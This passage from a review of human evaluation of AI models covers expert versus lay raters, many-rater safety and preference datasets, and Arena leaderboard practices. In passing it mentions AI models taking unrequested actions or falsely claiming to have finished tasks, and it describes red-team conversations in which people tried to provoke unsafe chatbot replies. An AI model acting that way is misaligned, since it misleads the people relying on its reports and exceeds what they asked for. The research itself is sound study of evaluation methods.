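| Crowd workers, separate stories (range over three days) | −0.08 to 0.06 | 0.10 to 0.29 | 0.02 to 0.27 | −0.05 to 0.31 |
| Crowd workers, side by side | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Teachers, separate stories | −0.06 | 0.65 | 1.28 | 0.73 |

When crowd workers rated stories separately, they hardly distinguished a person's writing from GPT-2's, and on some days they rated GPT-2's slightly higher on grammar or likability. The teachers saw a clear difference in everything except grammar. But when crowd workers could compare the two stories, the gap in their ratings on the other three qualities was roughly two-thirds of the teachers' gap. Much of their apparent lack of expertise therefore came from having no other story to compare with. The teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle their standards, whereas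 most crowd workers rated only one or two.

The teachers came from the researchers' personal networks, which could have skewed the result, but it held up with other teachers. Three certified teachers hired through the freelance site Upwork also scored the human stories higher. In *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023), three more teachers rated the human and GPT-2 stories in a random mix and again preferred the human ones, though less clearly on grammar.

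The original teachers agreed little with one another. Their Krippendorff's alpha reached 0.54 for the relevance of the GPT-2 stories, many of which wandered off the prompt, but was 0.25 or lower for everything else. For likability it was slightly below zero, so they agreed no better than chance on which stories were enjoyable. Two of them later discussed their ratings, except those for likability, of 60 stories on which they had differed most. In about a fifth of cases, one of them no longer agreed with their own earlier score. They reached a consensus on 80% of the stories.

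### Literary prose

Newer models make fewer obvious mistakes, so the choice of reader may matter more. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared human and AI excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 celebrated authors. Writers trained in Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes wrote the human excerpts, and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro generated the AI ones. The readers were 28 people with MFA training and 516 college-educated people recruited through Prolific. Each reader saw unlabelled pairs of one human and one AI excerpt, and chose which was closer to the author's style and which was better written.

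At first the models had only instructions and examples. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 authors.

The published results are odds ratios, which divide the odds that readers chose the AI excerpt by the odds that they chose the human one. This makes the preference look stronger than it does as a percentage. If readers choose the AI excerpt 74% of the time, the odds ratio is (0.74 / 0.26) / (0.26 / 0.74), or about 8. The table gives the share of comparisons that the AI won, converted from the odds ratios for the prompted models.

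| AI text and question | MFA-trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, closer to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Prompted, better written | 27% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned, closer to the author's style | 74% | 80% |
| Fine-tuned, better written | 58% | 70% |

The two groups reached opposite conclusions about the quality of the prompted models' writing. The general readers also agreed very little among themselves, with kappas of 0.10 for style and 0.08 for quality, against 0.58 and 0.41 for the MFA-trained readers. With 516 readers, even a slight overall preference for the AI text is hard to attribute to chance, but it doesn't reliably predict what any one reader will like.

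The MFA-trained readers had also written the human excerpts, though none of them judged their own, and they may have wanted human writers to win. Hiding the labels would not have removed such a bias if they could recognise the AI text. Detection software flagged 97% of the prompted AI excerpts, and the MFA-trained readers tended to like an excerpt less the higher it scored as machine-written. General readers showed no such tendency. Clichés and other measurable habits of style explained only about 16% of the effect, so it is unclear how much of it came from disliking the prose and how much from recognising its source. After fine-tuning, the software flagged only 3% of the AI excerpts, and the MFA-trained readers preferred the AI's writing more often than not.

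### Readers who can spot AI text

Some people recognise AI text very reliably. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) had annotators label 300 non-fiction articles as written by a person or by a model, and explain each decision. People who often used language models for writing did well without any training. The majority vote of five such people misclassified one of the 300 articles.

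A majority vote is more accurate than the individual raters. If five people were each right 93% of the time and made mistakes independently, their majority vote would also be wrong on about one article in 300. The AI text came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro, so the same raters might do worse on AI text from late 2026.

Answers in this task are either right or wrong, so researchers can identify experts by their accuracy instead of by a degree or job title. The relevant skill came from using chatbots. This complicates recruitment, because frequent users are often the target population for a new writing tool but are also the raters most likely to recognize which output is which in a blind comparison.

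### Medical answers

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) had five doctors and ten lay people rate the same AI answers to medical questions. ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 each answered the same 30 questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where the public asks for medical advice. Every rater rated all 90 answers without knowing which model had written them.

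The doctors rated the answers on logic, accuracy, completeness, urgency and potential harm, while the lay people rated how easy the answers were to understand and act on, and how far they trusted them. The doctors' scores clearly separated the three models, and ChatGPT did best on accuracy, completeness and conveying the right degree of urgency. The lay raters scored all three models well, with little difference between them. Their scores don't show whether lay people can tell a good medical answer from a mediocre one, because answers that are equally clear can still differ in accuracy.

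The more complete and accurate the doctors found a ChatGPT answer, the harder the lay raters found it to understand. That is plausible, since a fuller answer has more to take in, but it could also be chance. Five medical scores and three lay scores make 15 possible correlations for each model, or 45 in all, and about two of those would be significant at the 5% level by chance alone. The lay raters also averaged about 25 years old, and nearly all lived in Europe. Older patients with a worrying symptom might have judged the answers differently.

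*Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026) found a larger gap between experts and patients, who both rated answers written by physicians. The experts gave the answers an average of 5.00 for accuracy, style and precision. Patients gave them 2.50 for trust, 2.10 for comprehension and 2.30 for emotional tone. The experts' scores did not vary, which suggests that they treated the physicians' answers as the standard instead of judging them. The patients' low scores are more informative because they show that text doctors consider faultless can leave readers confused and unconvinced.

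### How often professionals agree

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) shows how much professionals disagree even after careful recruitment. It compared AI models with professionals on real work tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a set of slides. The recruited experts had at least four years' experience in their occupation, and 14 on average. They had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz, and fewer than 10% of applicants were selected to write tasks. Additional experts from each occupation graded the results.

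The graders saw the request and any reference files, then ranked the unlabelled pieces of work. A comparison took over an hour on average, and graders needed 109 minutes the first time they assessed a task. Each model attempted each of 220 tasks three times, and three graders judged each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model.

Two graders who judged the same work agreed 71% of the time, counting half credit when only one of them called a tie. Two graders who each chose between the model and the human by tossing a coin would score 50%. Ignoring ties and correcting for chance as kappa does gives (0.71 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.42. Patwardhan and colleagues considered the usual coefficients less suitable because the graders' scores have three ordered levels, although weighted kappa and a version of Krippendorff's alpha can handle such scores.

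In a further check, other experts re-rated work by GPT-5 that had lost to a professional's. In 23% of these second ratings, the expert thought the model's work was better. The check covered only the model's losses, so we don't know how many of its wins a second expert would have reversed. Some graders may also have guessed which work came from a model, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

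Patwardhan and colleagues published a revised version at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026. They kept the same agreement figures, but now describe the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as matching or beating the professionals in just under half of the tasks, where the first version had "just over half". Both versions give the figure as 47.6%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* has since reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, but that is comparable with the 2025 figure only if similar graders applied similar standards. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for its later model GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

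Doctors also disagree when a decision depends on priorities. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), 25 physicians each chose between two options in a series of clinical cases. Disagreement in the median case corresponds to a split of 18 to 7. If a study had taken the majority view of only three of these physicians as the expert answer, it would sometimes have reported the option that most of the 25 rejected.

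Presentation can influence experts too. In *MedArena* (2026), clinicians compared answers from different models. The answers they preferred had a median length of 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804 for the others. Bold text and lists also affected their choices. Adjusting for style left the ranking of the models largely the same, but it changed which model came first.

### Experts and products meant for lay people

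Researchers often treat expert ratings as the gold standard and lay ratings as a cheap approximation, which is reasonable when raters are judging correctness. Someone who reads only English can't tell whether a fluent translation from Chinese has reversed the meaning of a sentence. A patient may trust an answer that a doctor would recognise as dangerous, and a high lay rating then makes the answer more worrying.

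The same view fails when a company wants to know whether the public will like a product. If it wants to sell light fiction, the 516 general readers are a better guide than the 28 MFA-trained ones, although people who buy such books would be better still. A literary magazine might sensibly prefer the MFA-trained readers. For medical advice, a company needs doctors to check the content and patients to check whether they can follow it. It should report the two results separately, because an average of the experts' 5.00 and the patients' 2.10 would not represent either group.

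Professionals in the right field may still not be the people the work is meant for. GDPval's graders have the same occupation as the person who would normally produce the work. A fellow engineer is probably also the user of an engineering drawing. But when the work is a reply to a customer, the customer's opinion matters too, and GDPval did not collect it.

Lay raters aren't necessarily users either. Gehrmann and colleagues cite research that found crowd workers could judge some qualities of a summary but had great difficulty judging whether it was useful. One likely reason is that they don't need the summary. A student revising for an exam or a manager preparing for a meeting would have a purpose to judge it against, even without being an expert on summaries.

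### What changes along with expertise

Expert groups are usually small, because experts are scarce and expensive. The story experiment had three teachers at a time, and the medical one had five doctors, most of them still in specialist training. Small groups make the results less precise. In the literary study, the 95% confidence interval for preferring the fine-tuned AI's writing on quality runs from about 52% to 63% for the MFA-trained readers and from about 68% to 72% for the general readers. The trained readers' preference for the AI could therefore be very slight.

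Experts also tend to get better pay, more time and different instructions, so comparing the groups rarely isolates the effect of expertise. Karpinska's teachers each read 400 stories, while some crowd workers spent too little time on a story to have read it properly. Afolabi's doctors and lay people answered different questions. To separate these influences, researchers would need to give experts and lay people the same questions, practice and time, and vary the instructions within each group. The translation and story experiments did part of this, and in both, changing the task changed the raters' verdict even when the type of rater stayed the same.

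## Many-rater datasets and the sources of disagreement

When experts and lay people disagree about an answer, people within each group usually disagree too. Researchers can learn little about this disagreement from three raters per item. If two raters call a chatbot's reply safe and the third calls it unsafe, the public could be split 60 to 40 or 90 to 10, because three raters would often split two to one in either case. With 100 raters, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. Researchers who also keep each person's answers and background can check whether the same few people always object and whether they have anything in common.

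### DICES: one country, 350 conversations

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States rate the same 350 chatbot conversations for safety, whereas most projects use three to five raters per item. The conversations came from a larger collection in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply within five turns. Raters judged the last reply by answering 16 questions about harm, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. A "yes" to any question counted as "unsafe".

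The team wanted equal numbers of raters in 12 groups, one for each combination of three generations and four ethnic groups (Asian, Black, Latino and White). Equal group sizes make comparisons between groups more precise, but the pool doesn't have the same demographic makeup as the American population.

The researchers then removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104. They removed 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women, and 6 of the 29 Black raters but none of the 22 Latino raters. Each removal may have been justified, but removing a larger share of some groups than others can shift the results.

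The 104 remaining raters gave 36,400 verdicts, of which just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". Safety experts at the company had also labelled every conversation, and their label differed from the raters' majority verdict in 34% of cases. In 30% of conversations the experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe", and in 4% the reverse. Dozens of raters can still have objected to a conversation that the majority called "safe", so the experts' labels and the raters' verdicts conflict less than these figures suggest.

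*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a divisive conversation in which a person proposes to look for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when they return. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. The gap between women and men was only 6 percentage points.

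Homan and colleagues chose this conversation as an illustration, and with groups this small, chance alone could produce a 34-point gap in a few of the 350 conversations. Chance is a poor explanation here, given the history of lynching, but the gap is weak evidence about the typical conversation. In their analysis of a larger set of 1,340 conversations and 252 raters from the United States and India, ethnicity by itself made no clear difference to how often people objected, with other traits held constant.

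Some combinations of traits were associated with how often raters called a conversation unsafe. The analysis estimated that East Asian women were about half as likely as White men to do so, while South Asian women did so more often than White raters. Such estimates rest on few people. For Indigenous raters without a college education, the estimated odds of calling a conversation unsafe were 3.12 times those of comparable White raters, but the 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71, and the data include only ten Indigenous raters at any level of education. Homan and colleagues contradict themselves on age, reporting in one passage that older raters gave fewer "safe" verdicts and in another that younger raters called conversations unsafe more often.

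### D3CODE: offensive comments in 21 countries

For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries how offensive they found 4,554 English-language comments from social media. They recruited through an online survey panel, with quotas for eight regions and for gender and age. They aimed for at least 15% of raters in each region to be 50 or older, but reached only 13% in Latin America and 10% in sub-Saharan Africa. All raters had to report reading and writing English well. This requirement excludes most people in Brazil or Vietnam, and probably makes the national samples more alike than the nations are.

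Each person scored 40 comments on a five-point scale. Five of these were harmless and served as attention checks, and the team dropped anyone who failed one. At least three people from each region scored every comment, so each comment has at least 24 ratings. Earlier ratings suggested that half of the comments were likely to provoke disagreement, and another 40% mentioned a religion, gender or sexual orientation, so people would disagree less about an ordinary sample of comments.

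The same team had already analysed the ratings in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023). On a scale from 0 to 4, raters from Arab countries gave an average of 1.19 and those from Latin America 1.13. The lowest averages, both 0.80, came from Oceania and from the Sinosphere, the researchers' term for China and culturally related countries. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly, and the regional differences remained after adjusting for age, gender or social status. Chinese raters gave unusually low scores, but more than two-thirds of them were between 30 and 50, so their ages may partly explain the result. The regional differences remained when these raters were excluded.

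Davani and colleagues also took a majority vote within each region and looked for comments on which the regions differed. The regions disagreed most about comments that mentioned social groups. One comment, which blamed feminism for transgender athletes, counted as offensive in four regions and inoffensive in the other four. This split is weaker evidence of a cultural divide than it looks, because even if people everywhere were evenly divided on the comment, majority votes of three people in each region would split four to four about a quarter of the time.

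Raters could also answer that they did not understand a comment. Women gave this answer more often than men (5% of comments against 3%), and people over 50 more often than younger people. Raters in North America, Western Europe and Oceania gave it for about 6% of comments, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa. Most projects discard such answers, which removes more data from some groups than from others.

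### PRISM and Community Alignment: which answers people prefer

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) studied which chatbot answers people like, rather than which they find unsafe or offensive. They recruited 1,500 English speakers through Prolific, paid them £9 an hour, and asked each to fill in a survey and then hold up to six conversations with chatbots. Up to four models answered the opening message of each conversation, and participants scored each answer on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect". The dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 21 models from late 2023.

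The British and American participants came from samples matched to the census on age, ethnicity and gender, which Prolific offered only with at least 300 people per country. In other countries, the team ran 33 smaller studies with quotas, because most of the other people on Prolific live in Europe and North America. The participants were born in 75 countries, but they were still disproportionately White, Western and educated.

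The models' ranking varied with who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, and the small open model Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among Africans. However, the top ten also changed considerably between random samples of 100 participants, so part of the regional variation is probably due to chance.

Kirk and colleagues then tested what happens when a small panel chooses one model for everybody. Compared with representative panels, panels of 100 White Americans tended to choose models that suited the American sample as a whole slightly better but suited non-White participants less well, which an average over the whole population would have hidden. Even the most popular model in the American sample would be the first choice less than half the time (45%) when shown alongside three other models chosen at random, against 25% for a model picked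 at random.

PRISM's participants wrote their own messages, so each prompt has only one rater, and a difference in taste is hard to separate from a difference in topic. Zhang, Milli and colleagues addressed this with Community Alignment, a dataset from Meta, in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). The February 2026 version has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and at least ten people answered each of 2,582 prompts. Zhang and colleagues call Community Alignment the largest open multilingual dataset of its kind.

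The researchers say recruitment was hard. They gave a data-labelling company targets based on who uses generative AI in each country, and paid $28 to $90 an hour. Even after a second wave aimed at under-represented groups, 69% of the Indian raters were men. People over 55 struggled with the software, and some needed help by video call. The instructions were in English, even for those who rated answers in Hindi or Portuguese. This favoured the well educated. The researchers could extract a subset of 2,215 people balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but gave up on balancing education.

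| Dataset | What people judged | Raters | Ratings per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | Safety of 350 conversations | 123, of whom 104 passed checks | 104 after checks |
| D3CODE | Offensiveness of 4,554 comments | 4,309 | At least 24 |
| PRISM | Answers in their own 8,011 conversations | 1,500 | 1 |
| Community Alignment | Four responses at a time, in 233,319 comparisons | 3,603 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

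Ratings can reveal disagreement only if the responses being compared differ in ways raters care about. Zhang and colleagues found that when a model wrote four responses to an everyday request independently, only 15% of the sets had even one response that leaned towards traditional values, such as religion or deference to parents. In the other sets, a rater who wanted such a response could not choose one. For Community Alignment, the team told the model to write several responses at once that "represent diverse values", which in tests raised the figure to 60%. Low disagreement in older preference data may therefore be partly due to raters having similar responses to choose from.

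In a separate survey for the same project, the polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 people in each of the five countries. Participants chose between responses that expressed different values. Preferences varied widely within every country, and the five national distributions looked much alike. That analysis excluded a fourth option, the standard response of Meta's Llama model, which participants chose 61% of the time in the United States but only 35% in India, so whether countries differ depends partly on which choices are compared.

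### How much demographics explain

Some researchers conclude from such gaps that ratings from a narrow pool of people give a wrong picture of how safe or good a tool is. If Black and White raters differ by 34 points on a conversation, or Arab and Australian raters differ in how much they find offensive, the choice of raters partly determines the result. Others point out that a person's demographic group predicts very little about their answers.

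Some of the evidence for the second view comes from the same data. In the D3CODE ratings, Davani and colleagues attribute 39.5% of the variance to differences between individuals, 2.9% to countries and 0.7% to regions. Agreement was also poor among people from the same region, with coefficients of 0.09 to 0.14, compared with 0.09 to 0.11 between people from different regions.

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, trained models to predict how each rater would label comments for toxicity. Adding components for the rater's sociodemographic groups did not significantly improve the predictions. The ecological fallacy is the error of inferring what a person thinks from the average of that person's group. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, found that raters' backgrounds and attitudes accounted for less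 than 10% of the variance in several datasets of subjective judgements.

Both findings can be correct, because groups can have very different averages even when group membership explains little of the variance. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 60% of group A and 40% of group B call a reply unsafe, so 50% do overall. The variance of a yes-or-no answer with a 50% average is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each group's average is 0.1 away from the overall one, so the variance between groups is 0.1² = 0.01. Group membership explains only 4% of the variance, yet a study that recruits only from group A will report that most people find the reply unsafe, and one that recruits only from group B will report the opposite.

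As a study adds raters, the main source of error shifts from which individuals it happens to sample to where it recruits them. With three raters from group A, the typical error from random sampling is about 28 percentage points, compared with 10 points from leaving out group B. With 100 raters, the sampling error falls to 5 points, but the error from leaving out group B stays at 10. The two errors are equal at 24 raters.

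Predicting an individual's answer from demographics is harder than finding a difference between groups. In the example, knowing a person's group raises the chance of guessing their answer correctly from 50% to 60%. If instead 80% of group A and 60% of group B called the reply unsafe, the gap would still be 20 points, but the best guess would be "unsafe" for everybody, so knowing the group would not improve accuracy.

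Overall shares of variance can also hide effects on particular items. The 2.9% for countries in D3CODE measures whether some countries are stricter in general. If two countries are equally strict but object to different comments, their averages will match. Similarly, the gap over the lynching conversation can exist without a clear effect of ethnicity across 1,340 conversations.

So researchers should recruit widely but should not assume that one member of a group represents the rest. About 30% of the Black raters did not call the lynching conversation unsafe, so a panel with only one Black member would often have missed the majority view among Black raters. Demographic quotas also leave out traits that may matter more. In D3CODE, people who cared more than their compatriots about protecting others from harm gave offence scores that were 0.14 points higher for each extra point on a five-point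 questionnaire.

### Ten ratings, divided six to four

Suppose ten people score how harmful a chatbot's reply is, from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful). Six give it a 4 and four give it a 1.

| Age group | Scores |
|---|---|
| Under 35 | 4, 4, 1, 1, 1 |
| 35 and over | 4, 4, 4, 4, 1 |

A majority vote labels the reply harmful, just as a unanimous vote would. The label doesn't show that four raters disagreed, how close the vote was, or how harmful the reply is. It can also change with the choice of raters. If 60% of the public would call the reply harmful, a random panel of three would reach the opposite verdict 35% of the time.

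The mean reflects the strength of each opinion. Here it is (6 × 4 + 4 × 1) / 10 = 2.8, slightly below the middle of the scale, so a team that accepts any reply with a mean under 3 would accept this one, even though a majority vote would reject it. The mean also doesn't show that the raters split into two groups, neither of which gave a score near 2.8.

Reporting the full distribution, 40% at 1 and 60% at 4, avoids both problems. Readers can see the two camps and apply their own threshold. A safety team might review every reply that at least 30% of raters find harmful. But the distribution doesn't show who is in each camp, or whether the six objectors object to everything. It is also harder to use when a company has to choose between two models, because someone must still decide how much weight to give each camp.

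Two of the five younger raters and four of the five older ones found the reply harmful. This difference matters if the raters' ages don't match the users'. If 90% of the tool's users are under 35, the weighted share is 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 80% = 44%, and the majority verdict changes from harmful to not harmful. But ten ratings are far too few to support this conclusion, because a split at least this uneven would occur about half the time even if age made no difference. Reporting by age also discards the variation within each age group, and another grouping, such as by gender, might give a different result.

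A multilevel model uses all the raters' other scores to separate the sources of a rating. In a simple version:

score = overall average + item + group + rater + remainder

Suppose the ten people have scored many other replies, and the average score across all replies and raters is 2.0. This reply averages 2.8, which is 0.8 higher. The model estimates that these ten people score 0.3 points higher than the full pool, so it attributes only the other 0.5 to the reply. Now take one older rater who gave the reply a 4. If older people score 0.2 higher than average and this person scores 0.6 higher than other older people, the model breaks the 4 down as 2.0 (overall average) + 0.5 (reply) + 0.2 (age group) + 0.6 (individual rater) + 0.7 (unexplained). The unexplained 0.7 may be a strong reaction to this reply or a misclick.

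The model also pulls its estimates for people and groups with few ratings towards the average, which limits the influence of chance results. But it can't do any of this from ten ratings of a single item, because those ratings can't separate a rater's harshness from the harmfulness of the reply. Homan and colleagues had more than 100,000 rater-conversation pairs, and their largest models took days to run.

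The terms an analyst includes in the model determine what it discards. The simple version assumes that older people are stricter by the same amount on every reply. A conversation like the one about lynching violates that assumption, and the group's particular reaction to it is left in the remainder along with rating slips. Analysts can add a term that lets the group effect vary by item, but they need many raters per group to estimate it. If they publish only the estimate of 0.5 for the reply, readers still can't see the two camps, just as they can't from the mean.

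All these methods except the majority vote and the mean require each rater's answer, so if a team publishes only one combined label per item, later users of its data can't choose a different method. DICES includes so many individual ratings that other researchers can draw small panels from it to simulate cheaper studies.

### Tighter guidelines

A team can try to prevent disagreement with more precise instructions instead of analysing it. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger and colleagues (2022) distinguish prescriptive from descriptive annotation. In prescriptive annotation, raters apply the researchers' rule whatever they think of it, so if two raters disagree, one has made a mistake or the rule is unclear. In descriptive annotation, raters give their own opinions, and disagreement is part of the result.

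PRISM and Community Alignment take the descriptive approach. Community Alignment's instructions told people to rely on their own preferences and ignore what the company might value. The expert labels in DICES are closer to the prescriptive approach, since the experts also write the company's rating guidelines. That role may explain some of the 34% mismatch between the experts and the other raters.

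In D3CODE, half of the raters read a definition of extremely offensive language, which mentioned profanity and hurtful words meant to insult a person or group, and the other half used their own idea of it. Regional differences were smaller among those who had read the definition, but Davani and colleagues still found them significant. The definition was only one sentence, so a longer policy with worked examples and training would probably narrow the differences further.

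For the reply with ten ratings, a rule that any mention of a drug dose without a warning counts as harmful might turn a six-to-four split into a unanimous rating, without changing what the four dissenters thought of the reply. High agreement under such a rule shows that people can apply it consistently, which is what a company needs when it checks a chatbot against a written policy. It doesn't show that users agree with the policy's definition of harm. A study of what users find acceptable should let them use their own standard and make the question clear.

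The worst case is a task with a loose definition where the instructions don't specify whether raters should follow it or use their own judgement. Raters will differ in which they do, and nobody can then tell whether a disagreement reflects an error or a difference of opinion.

### Predicting which items will divide raters

Asking dozens of raters to judge a reply that everyone finds harmless wastes their time. If software could predict which items raters will disagree on, a team could send those to many raters and the rest to a few. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, tested such predictions on three existing datasets of offensive, hateful and toxic comments. Given only a comment's text, their models had to predict how much its ratings varied.

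The correlation between predicted and actual variation was about 0.3 to 0.45. To find items with two opposing camps, Zhang and Çöltekin also propose an "opposition index":

index = 2 × (the smaller of the low and high shares) × (1 − the middle share)

It runs from 0, when at least one end of the scale has no ratings, to 1, when half the raters choose each end. The reply with ten ratings scores 2 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.8. The models could separate comments with no opposition from those with some, but they gave the most polarised comments scores of only about 0.4.

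Part of the reason is that disagreement depends on the raters as well as the text. One comment criticises men who call their girlfriends "bitches and hoes". Two of five raters marked it offensive, perhaps because of the quoted words, and three did not, perhaps because the writer condemns those words. A model may detect that a comment quotes an insult, but it has no information about which kind of reader will see it.

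The observed disagreement that the models are meant to predict is also partly due to chance, because the datasets averaged only about four, eleven and five ratings per item. The correlations were highest for the dataset with eleven, as one would expect if noise were part of the problem, though the datasets also differ in other ways. Predictions of this quality can help a team decide which items need extra raters, but they can't show that an item is uncontroversial, because the models underestimate disagreement on the items where it is highest.

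## Open voting sites and recruited panels

Arena and HUMAINE publish rankings of AI models based on which answers people prefer. Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, lets anyone vote. HUMAINE, run by the recruitment company Prolific, pays people selected by age, ethnicity and politics. Arena has far more votes than HUMAINE but far less information about the voters.

### How Arena turns votes into scores

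A visitor to Arena types a prompt, and the site shows answers from two models it has chosen, side by side and labelled only "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

Visitors see different pairs of models, so a simple count of wins would favour those that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which accounts for each opponent's strength, and counts a tie as half a win for each side. It converts the results into points using the chess convention that a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A model that leads by 100 points should win about 64% of the time, and one that leads by 10 points about 51%.

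Arena's ranking, like others based on pairwise comparisons, doesn't show whether people found the answers good enough, but the "both are bad" votes do. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used these votes to test whether voters' standards change. They analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that stayed the same throughout. In 14 pairs that were often compared in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Individual voters became harsher over time, and people who first voted in 2024 were harsher from the start than those who first voted in 2023.

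Relative judgements were steadier. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change. This supports Arena's decision to rank models by comparisons, since approval rates from 2023 and 2024 would not mean the same thing. Harder questions may explain some of the rise in "both are bad" votes, though the rise also appeared on easy English prompts. The vote log contains no prompt text, so it can't be used to check how much harder the questions became.

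### Who votes

Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. By June 2026, it had more than 10 million monthly users and had collected over 82 million votes from 700 million conversations. Arena also sells evaluations, and its customers include AI developers whose models it ranks. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, puts Arena's annualised revenue from paid evaluations at $100 million. In October, Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

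Outside researchers know very little about the voters. The log that Chen and colleagues used identifies each voter by a code derived from a network address. People in an office or university can share one address, and one person can vote from several. The log also records the language of the prompt, but not the voter's age, country or occupation. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) analyses a later public release of about 136,000 votes on 53 models from April to July 2025. That release also covers many languages, from which researchers can infer that the voters are not all English speakers, but little else.

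Voters also select themselves twice, first by visiting the site and then by voting. Arena's totals work out to one vote per eight or nine conversations, although visitors can also chat with a single model, which gives them nothing to compare.

LMArena argues in its account of the method that anonymous models, fresh prompts and a changing crowd of users reduce bias. Anonymity stops voters from favouring a brand they like, but neither anonymity nor a larger number of votes makes the voters resemble any other group of people.

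*Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) argues that preference votes reward answers that seem helpful but do little to make models correct, honest or safe. In 2026 Arena introduced a ranking that also takes factual accuracy into account. It has since added an alignment ranking that, according to IT之家, covers whether a model takes actions nobody requested or falsely claims to have finished a task.

### Private testing

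Developers can test unreleased models on Arena under code names. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argue that this practice distorts the ranking because a developer could release the version with the best score and never publish the others. In battles collected from January to March 2025, they found 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, ten from Google and none from academic labs.

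Choosing the highest score among several versions of a model inflates the result, even when the versions are identical. A new model's score on Arena can have a margin of error of about 20 points either way. With that margin, the highest score among ten identical versions would be about 15 points too high on average, and the highest among 27 would be about 20 points too high.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from the AI company Cohere, to Arena. They scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that can test several versions in private can pick the highest score to publish.

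*The Leaderboard Illusion* and Arena disagree about how much testing multiple versions raises a score. The paper gives inconsistent results from its simulation. One passage reports a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, and another reports about 50 points from testing 20. Arena objects that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread of scores. Arena estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to disappear as new votes arrive.

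Arena's argument applies only to leads that come from luck, which more votes will correct. If voters really prefer one version of a model, its lead will last. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them, and chance would rarely produce a gap that large.

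Arena considers it a benefit that developers can test many versions of a model, because this helps them find their best one. The benefit depends on how closely the voters' tastes match those of the people who will use the model. A company that tests 27 versions can pick the one Arena's visitors like most, and may then rank above a slightly better model whose developer submitted only one version.

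Arena says that its testing policy has been public since March 2024 and that any developer may submit several versions if there is capacity. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that Arena's first response, on social media, did not address the selective publication of scores. In its longer reply, Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes. That rule addresses scores inflated by luck but not models tailored to the voters, and it does not apply to a developer that tests exactly ten versions.

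### Unequal access to data

Each battle can also give a developer a real user's prompt. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, received a combined 29.7%. On some days, a single model from OpenAI or Google took part in up to 34% of battles. The highest share for any model from Reka, a small startup, was 3.3%.

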